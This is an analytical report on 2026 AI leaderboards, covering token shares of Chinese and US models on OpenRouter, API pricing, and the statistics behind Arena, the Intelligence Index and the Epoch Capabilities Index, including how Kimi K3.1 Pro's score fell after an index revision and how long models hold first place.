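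Chinese models therefore processed at least 50% of all tokens that week and US models at least 11%, while the remaining 39% could belong to either. The Chinese lead of more than four to one holds only among the top nine models. The growth rates are also unreliable, because a country's total jumps whenever one of its models enters the top nine. That probably explains why the Chinese total grew by 51% in a week when the whole platform grew by less than 4%.

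OpenRouter's users are not typical of AI users as a whole. The platform doesn't count consumer apps, companies' own servers or requests sent directly to a lab's API. But its users aren't mainly Chinese companies boosting their own country's models. In one week in July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens US firms used on the platform, according to Gordon.

Software agents also inflate the token count, because they resend their instructions, files and earlier results at every step. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that OpenRouter attributed to a person. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026).

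Chinese labs have won a large share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter but a much smaller share of the spending. Open-weight models processed 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of all spending. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models are Chinese, and they account for 83% of the tokens in that category, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

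### Are Chinese models still cheap?

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, 3.75 times the $4 it charges for K2.6. K3 does about 3.2 times as much computation per token, so less of the increase is profit than it appears. K3 also used fewer output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, 132 million against 166 million for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At list prices, the output for the whole set of tests would therefore cost about three times as much as before.

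The prices below are from July 2026. The cost per task is Artificial Analysis's average for its tests and depends on how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $1.80 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | $0.04 |

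K3 still cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8, but nearly as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04. Z.ai also raised its API prices, by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, when requests rose by about 400% and it was short of computing capacity. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in mid-August, around the launch of the finished V4-Pro. All three companies charged more around the time they had a new flagship to sell, so higher prices are another reason to release one.

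Smaller models have become a separate, much cheaper market. About 90% of the tokens that V4.1-Flash processes are cache reads, meaning the host reuses stored results for text the model recently processed. These tokens cost around 0.6 cents per million, about 80% less than for similar models such as GLM-5.3-Flash. Models of this class are enough for many jobs. Tunguz (2026) found that six popular models delivered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

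Gordon writes that Chinese companies sacrifice profit margins to gain market share, but their accounts only partly support this. A survey by the bank UBS found gross margins of 20% to 40% at most Chinese developers, according to Yicai Global, so these companies were covering the direct cost of their service. Z.ai's margin was 26% in the first half of 2026, down from 50% a year earlier, and MiniMax's was 18%, up from 12%. Both companies earn a gross profit, but far too little to pay for their research.

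On OpenRouter, the average price per million paid tokens fell 84%, from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 33% of that drop to greater use of cached text, 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 16% to a larger proportion of input, which costs less than output. These shifts lower the average even if labs don't cut their list prices, so it can keep falling while the best Chinese models become more expensive.

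## How leaderboards turn tests into ranks, and where the ranks mislead

Customers often consult a leaderboard before they switch models, so labs benefit greatly from a high rank. That rank depends partly on how the leaderboard's operator collects and combines results. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader. Four days later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and the same model's score fell to 46, which put it 12 points behind.

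### Arena: votes between two answers

Arena converts its users' votes between anonymous answers into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If model A's rating is *d* points above model B's, A's chance of winning a vote is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 39-point lead wins about 56% of votes, rising to 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

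Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, which lets it compare models that voters have never compared directly. If model A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, A's rating should be about 200 points above C's, and A should win 76% of votes against C.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. For two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their ratings is about 681/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of votes comparing them directly. After 3,000 votes, the margin is still about 12 points. A model with a five-point lead wins only 50.7% of these votes, and Arena would need about 18,500 of them to be confident of the lead.

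The ratings also reflect taste, since voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers. In 2024 Arena added terms for length and formatting to its formula to estimate how people would vote between answers of similar style. It has no similar adjustment for confident mistakes, which voters can't easily catch in a long proof. But Arena avoids one of the main problems of fixed tests, because labs can't train a model on the exact requests that users will write next week.

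### The Intelligence Index: a weighted average

The Intelligence Index multiplies each test score by a weight and adds up the results:

Index = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *s*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ is the model's score on test *k*, out of 100, and the weights *w*ₖ sum to 1. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and weights itself. In version 5, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The table compares the weights Artificial Analysis used in September with those in its current methodology.

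| Test | What the model has to do | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5 | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work tasks | 10% | – | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 10% | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | – | 15% | Yes |
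| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 10% | 10% | No |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | – | 15% | No |
| CritPt (v2 hard subset in v5) | Research-level physics | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in v5) | Expert questions | 10% | 10% | No |
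| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – | No |

AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's, based partly on AI judges' comparisons of two models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's leading rating of 1812 becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 of a possible 15 points to the model's total.

The Index's method is easy to follow, but choosing the weights takes judgement. The analyst scaling01 objects that the method ignores how hard each test is and how well it separates models, but still thinks the Index matches users' experience well. scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

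Each revision of a leaderboard can change a model's total, so Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, stores the scores from each version separately. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, Kimi K3 had 57 points in July and 60 in early September. Later that month, it had 44 on version 4.3. The three-point rise probably came from an August patch that introduced new grading models and, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), raised scores slightly.

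### The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale for many tests

The ECI uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had answered different questions. Each AI model gets one capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and the predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 145 should score 38% and a model at 155 should score 62%. With a slope of 0.3, those scores become 18% and 82%, so the steeper benchmark separates the two models much better.

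Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. Models can be compared even if they were given different tests, because the estimates account for how hard each test is. The scale is arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

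This approach reduces the influence of hand-picked weights, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. scaling01 first predicted K3's ECI from its Intelligence Index score and got 158.3. A second estimate, based on K3's results on individual benchmarks, was 155.5. K3 had done poorly on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The two estimates are consistent because their uncertainty ranges overlap, but K3 looked better on the Index, which contained no mathematics test of that kind.

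A single capability number also hides uneven skills. Two models can have the same ECI even if one is much better at coding and the other at science.

### When a lead is a statistical tie

Epoch AI publishes an uncertainty range with most scores. At the end of 2025, several models were too close to rank:

| Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 150.3–156.4 |
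| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.2 | 148.4–151.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |

Qwen3-Max is 0.2 points above Kimi K2 Thinking, but Qwen3-Max's range is more than 13 points wide, so the data don't show which is better. It isn't even clear that Qwen3-Max ranks below Gemini 3 Pro. K2 Thinking's range is much narrower and lies entirely below GPT-5.1's, which is good evidence that GPT-5.1 was the stronger model. First place was also uncertain, because the ranges of the top three overlap heavily.

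Individual tests can have large margins of error too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67% to 64%, a difference of two tasks out of 66. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which evens out luck within a task, but we still don't know how the models would do on 66 other tasks.

Version 5's overall score has a 95% margin of about three points either way, estimated roughly from the number of tasks in each test. Most of that margin comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and the physics test, which have only 40 to 70 tasks each but together carry 35% of the weight. Some of the luck cancels out when comparing models, since they all face the same tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 58 to 57 over GPT-6 Astra is still too small to show that it is the better model. K3.1 Pro's three-point deficit on the old version was near the margin, while a 12-point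 deficit is well outside it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's change of score

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model fourth of 215 when it came out, although the shorter comparison in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) suggested it was second. Pearl's *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (2026) reports that The Decoder calculated the gap between open and closed models would shrink from 12 points to three once Moonshot published the weights. Version 5 of the benchmark came out before the weights did, and the gap was back at 12 points.

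Opus 5.5 happened to score 58 on both versions, which makes the totals look more comparable than they are. But GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 53 to 50. Multiplying the difference between K3.1 Pro's and Opus 5.5's scores on each test by that test's weight shows where the new gap comes from. Most of the scores below are from Artificial Analysis (2026). K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode result is from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), and the results on AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf are from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

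| Test | Private | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Index points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | Yes | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 73% | 70% | −0.2 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 31% | 26% | −0.3 |

These six tests account for about 11 of the 12 points. The rest comes from rounding and the three tests not shown, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro is ahead.

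Some of the deficit already existed on version 4.3. K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 52% to 61% on the original Humanity's Last Exam and by 25% to 32% on the original CritPt, which together cost it 1.6 points. The widening therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

- Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test: 3.8 points
- FrontierCode 2.0, also new: 3.1 points
- the change to HLE-Diamond: 2.2 points
- the change to the harder CritPt: 0.9 points
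- the lower weight of GDP.pdf, where K3.1 Pro is stronger: 0.3 points

This adds up to slightly more than the nine points by which the gap grew. Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests, and Opus 5.5 probably had a small lead on those.

The result depends on the weights. If Artificial Analysis had given Terminal-Bench-Science's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro would have been about eight points behind. Science deserves a place in a general index, but whether it should count for 10% or 25% is a matter of judgment.

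### Contamination, targeted training or different tasks?

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer without working it out. In targeted training, which is subtler, a lab has its model practise on new tasks that resemble those in a well-known test. The model may gain a real skill, but the test score will overstate its ability at other kinds of work.

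杨 links the wider gap to the replacement of public questions with private ones, which would suggest contamination. But about six of the ten points in the breakdown come from tests with public questions. If K3.1 Pro had mainly memorised public tests, most of the gap should come from the private ones. However, Terminal-Bench-Science has public questions but is so new that labs have had little time to train for it, so it may work almost like a private test for now.

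Other results count against contamination as the main cause. K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA, which uses private tasks. In July, before AA-Briefcase joined the Index, Kimi K3 was rated 1543 on that fully private test, second to Claude Fable 5 at 1574. And when Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published, along with others that had become too easy, and the median model lost only 0.6 points. Widespread memorisation of the published questions should have caused a larger drop, although the median doesn't rule out memorisation by individual labs.

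The scores on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to explain. K3.1 Pro fell from 52% on the original to 37% on HLE-Diamond, while Opus 5.5 rose from 61% to 68%. If the revision removed questions with wrong official answers, models that had memorised those answers would lose points, and models that had worked out the correct ones would gain. But K3.1 Pro's drop could also come from the half of HLE-Diamond that tests knowledge, which its extra post-training would have improved little. Without separate knowledge and reasoning scores for K3.1 Pro, either explanation could be right.

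The evidence for targeted training is stronger, and most of it comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3 scored 13% on this test and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. The test makes up 10% of the Index, so that improvement added 5.4 points, about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point rise over K3. On the independent tests that Franzen lists, K3.1 Pro gained only five percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and two each on CritPt and SciCode. It was released no more than seven weeks after Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the Index.

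Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science with the same agent software and passes a task only if every check succeeds, which makes their scores comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 63% on the science version, while K3.1 Pro scored 67% and 34%. K3.1 Pro can clearly operate a command line, so it must lack something else the science tasks need, whether scientific knowledge or practice with such problems.

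Moonshot could have achieved this by training on general software work, without aiming at the test. Speed may also have helped, because K3.1 Pro generates about 77 tokens a second, twice as many as K3, and slower models are more likely to exceed Terminal-Bench's time limits.

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 with maintainers of open-source projects. Unlike Terminal-Bench, it requires a code change to be good enough for a maintainer to accept. A change that works can still fail if it alters too much or doesn't fit the project's style. In Artificial Analysis's runs, automated tests and an AI judge apply the criteria, although 杨 writes that maintainers do the scoring. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, almost the same as K3.1 Pro, so a low score here isn't by itself a sign of contamination. DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash reached 28%, despite scoring 14 points below K3.1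 Pro on the overall Index.

Something similar had happened to Kimi K3 in September, when its gap behind Claude Opus 5 grew from three points on the summer version of the Index to seven on version 4.3. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis had raised the weight of private tests from 20% to 45%. But 3.6 points of the seven-point gap came from a public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Opus 5 scored 49% and K3 scored 13%.

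These results suggest that K3.1 Pro is very good at a narrower range of work than its score of 55 implied. Version 5's harder and more varied tasks explain more of its fall than private questions do. Contamination may have contributed on Humanity's Last Exam, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Private testing on Arena

Arena has a different weakness, because labs can test unreleased models on it under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that labs could publish their best variant's score and withhold the others.

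Picking the best of many scores favours luck. If a lab tests 27 equally good variants and each receives 3,000 votes, random variation would put the highest about 13 points above its true rating on average. Singh and colleagues also ran a smaller test of this kind on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

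Fresh votes after the release correct for luck, but a lab that tested many variants still benefits from having found the one Arena's voters like best. A lab with only one attempt can't optimise for those voters in the same way. For example, in April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

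The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. More data lets a lab learn what Arena users ask and prefer. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Chinese labs released most of their models with open weights at the time, so the unequal access probably favoured their US competitors.

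Arena disputed much of this. It said that the study contained errors and that Arena's rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also argued that any lab could submit more models, so Arena wasn't treating a company unfairly if another chose to run more tests. Arena added that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so a gain there may not carry over to people's votes. This is a fair objection to the estimated size of the effect, but it doesn't address selective publication. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which develops its own models and had an interest in the outcome.

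After the Llama 4 episode, Arena said that Meta should have made clear it had customised its model. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests for others to inspect and revised its policy. It rejected publishing scores for models that are never released, because nobody else could test them, but was open to changing how it selects models for votes. Neither response limits how many variants a lab may try.

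### Maximum effort at maximum cost

The top entries on the Intelligence Index mostly show each model at its highest reasoning effort, which many customers won't pay for. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, at an average cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, at $0.98 per task. K3.1 Pro, which scores 46, is therefore 12 points behind Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but 11 points ahead of it at low effort.

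Version 5 widened the gap between scores at low and maximum effort, from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27 per task. It ranks third, behind a model that scores three points higher but costs eight times as much. A customer who compares only the ranks would not see that difference in price.

It makes sense for operators to test at maximum effort, because this shows what a model can do when cost is no obstacle. Artificial Analysis also publishes charts of score against cost and results for other settings, but the single ranking that reaches the headlines doesn't include them.

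### Scores that labs publish themselves

Labs choose which benchmarks to show when they announce a model. Moonshot published results on 35 for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 12 vision tests, 12 agent tests and eight coding tests in the list, but only three for reasoning and knowledge. The list had no tests of long texts, biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and its mathematics tests were weak. The wins over Opus 4.8 therefore support a claim about coding, agents and vision, but provide little evidence about the fields that Moonshot left out.

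Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro hold up better. They included its poor result on Terminal-Bench-Science, which Artificial Analysis confirmed days later:

| Terminal-Bench-Science | Moonshot's figures | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 63% |

Moonshot's published figures are four or five points higher for all three models, but the order and the gaps are nearly the same. Anyone who read them closely on 23 October could have predicted a worse result on a version of the Index with more science in it.

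Sources can report different scores for the same model on the same test. Moonshot scored Opus 5.5 at 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just ahead of its own model at 65.7%. Three weeks later, Alibaba's charts for Qwen4-Max showed Opus 5.5 at 59.6%. Differences in the software that connects a model to the command line can cause such a gap, which is larger than most of the leads that labs advertise.

### Why the operators keep changing the tests

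A test stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly. In the ECI formula, a small gain in capability raises the score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current score. That product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same gain moves the score only about a fifth as much at 95%. Errors in the questions and luck can then outweigh real differences between models.

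Artificial Analysis removes such tests. In January 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that labs had often cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September. Labs learn quickly which tests count, so an operator also has to find new ones that measure something useful. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that improving a model's score on a test is easy compared with knowing which test to improve on.

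Frequent changes to the Index make it harder to follow a model's progress. Artificial Analysis used nine versions between January and November 2026, counting small corrections. It says it held back updates to keep scores stable through several major launches, then updated the Index in September because models were improving so fast (Artificial Analysis (2026)). By then it had also announced that version 5 would contain a larger share of private tests. K3.1 Pro came out seven weeks later, so Artificial Analysis can't have planned the change in response to that model's high score.

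Outsiders can't check a private test's questions for mistakes or repeat its results, so they have to trust the operator. Artificial Analysis makes this easier by publishing its methods and samples of some private tests. The questions also aren't entirely secret, because testing a closed model means sending them to the lab's servers, though the operator doesn't send the correct answers.

AI judges may also favour models from their own family. On AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare the submissions, and all three companies have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce favouritism towards any one family, but none is Chinese. K3's second place in July suggests that any bias against Chinese models on this test was not large.

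Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over a longer period on one continuous scale. This index is more favourable to K3.1 Pro, which reached the level of an earlier closed US model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

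## How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for almost a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Short leads began before the wave of Chinese releases. After GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the next three leaders each held it for five or six weeks, and DeepSeek didn't release R1 until January 2025.

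### First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In the table below, a lead runs from a model's release to the release of a higher-scoring model. The margin is the model's score minus the previous leader's. The scores down to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. Epoch AI reported the last two scores in November, after more updates to the scale.

| Model | Company | First place from | ECI | Margin | Days in first place |
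|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 104 |
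| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |
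| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | up to 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 9 September 2026 | 169 | – | about 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 5 | roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November |

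Fable 5 may have lost first place a little earlier than 9 September, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the first of that month.

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, ten models held the lead for an average of 44 days each. Leads shortened only slightly over that stretch, from an average of 46 days for the first five to 41 for the last five.

Companies keep first place much longer than individual models do. An OpenAI model led on all but 39 of the 635 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. Six of the ten leads since March 2025 ended because OpenAI released a better model than its own leading one.

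Some of these dates depend on tiny score differences. Fable 5 is 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro in the table, but in an August version of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. If the August order is right, Fable 5 never led, and GPT-5.5 Pro may have stayed first from April into September, longer than o1 did. GPT-4's record is also less precise than it looks, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points and each model's range of uncertainty is more than six points wide.

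### First place on the Intelligence Index

GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when it came out in January 2026, one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Opus 4.6 took first place in early February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Later that month, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went four points ahead of Opus 4.6 (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were tied, and GPT-5.5 then broke the tie (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

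| First place from | Model | Score | Next best | Version | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 57 | 4.0 | 35 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 61.4 | 4.0 | 45 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 60 | 4.1 | 39 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 63 | 4.1.1 | 8 alone |
| 9 September | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 51 | 4.3 | 13 shared |
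| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 53 | 4.3 | 36 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 58 | 5 | 12 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 59 | 5 | still first on 18 November |

The release date of Opus 5.5 is the least certain. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) gives it as 22 September, but also wrongly ranks the model first on 10 November, by which time two others had passed it.

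Fable 5 kept first place through an unusually busy July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, OpenAI and Meta released GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 within the next two days, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring above 50 on the Index. By 17 July, six companies did, and four of the ten highest-scoring models were less than ten days old.

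None of the four launches produced a new leader, but GPT-5.6 Sol cut Fable 5's lead from four points to one and cost well under half as much per task. Fable 5 kept the lead until 24 July, when another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61 to Fable 5's 60. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) calls the two models "effectively tied".

Artificial Analysis revised the Index five times between June and the end of October, and no revision alone put a different model in first place. The August revision left the same models on top, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The September revisions cut Fable 5.1's score from 66 to 53 within eight days, but they didn't cause its tie with GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's previous best model by five points on the old version and six on the new one, so OpenAI needed a better model to draw level.

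Gemini 4 Carbon is a harder case, because it took first place the day after version 5 of the Index came out and led by a single point. It had the best scores on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Both tests were new to the Index and make up a quarter of the total, so Carbon might not have led on the old version. But Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon lost three points in the same revision, which counts against the idea that the new tests favour Google's models. Carbon was also open only to selected users. Among models anyone could buy, Opus 5.5 stayed first until 9 November.

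Between 23 April and 9 November, seven models led for an average of 29 days, if the tie counts as part of Fable 5.1's lead. Three of the seven took first place by only about a point. Suppose a new leader counts only if it beats the old one by more than three points. Then there were four leads in those 200 days:

| Model | Clear lead | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 9 June | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June to 1 September | 84 |
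| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 to 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September to 9 November | 48 |

Without those one-point changes, the average rises to 50 days, so they account for close to half of the apparent speed. Anthropic was responsible for most of the changes, as OpenAI was on the ECI, and held first place, alone or shared, for the five months from 28 May to 28 October.

### Where Chinese models have led

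No Chinese model has led the ECI or the Intelligence Index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of first place on the Intelligence Index, the closest any Chinese model had come in 2026.

Chinese models have led narrower leaderboards. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Arena voters preferred it to every leading US model for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3's other ranks that month varied widely. The Arena results in the table cover 13 to 19 July and come from IT之家's weekly rankings summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

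| Board | Kimi K3's rank | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1 | Kimi K3 |
| AutomationBench-AA, business workflows | 1 | Kimi K3 |
| AA-Briefcase, long office projects | 2 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Intelligence Index | 3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks | 3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Arena, text | 9 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Arena, coding questions within text | 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

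K3 lost its lead in front-end coding within four months. IT之家 reported that K3.1 Pro entered that leaderboard in 12th place in the week of 9 to 15 November and was the highest-ranked Chinese model. K3 must therefore have ranked lower.

On Arena's text board, K3 fell from ninth to 20th over the same four months because newer models came in above it, although its own rating rose from 1486 to 1487. The top rating rose from 1507 to 1526, which Gemini 4 Carbon reached in its first week on the board. K3.1 Pro did no better than its predecessor, with a rating of 1485 and 24th place. The extra post-training that gave it 11 more points on the Intelligence Index apparently made no difference to people voting on ordinary conversations.

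Older models can also stay near the top of Arena for months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was still among the top eight on the text board in mid-November. First place can change without a new release. In July, Opus 4.7 overtook the newer Fable 5 on coding questions by 1553 to 1551, a difference well within the margin of error.

GPT-6 Astra was in first place on AutomationBench-AA by 9 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). K3.1 Pro scored 73% in October, four points above Astra's September result. Five days after K3.1 Pro's launch, Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score.

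### First place among open-weight models

Chinese labs have led the open-weight rankings for much longer. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that the best Chinese open model overtook the best US one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Chinese models then stayed ahead on both Arena and the Intelligence Index through January 2026, when the report's data ends. During that time, first place moved quickly from one Chinese lab to another. The table shows these changes on the Intelligence Index and dates each model by the release of its weights, where that date is known. GLM-5's date is from Epoch AI and is a day earlier than the one on Z.ai's own list.

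| Leading open-weight model in 2026 | From | Score and version |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February | 50 (4.0) |
| Kimi K2.6, soon tied with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 20 April | 54 (4.0) |
| MiniMax M3 | early June | 54.7 (4.0) |
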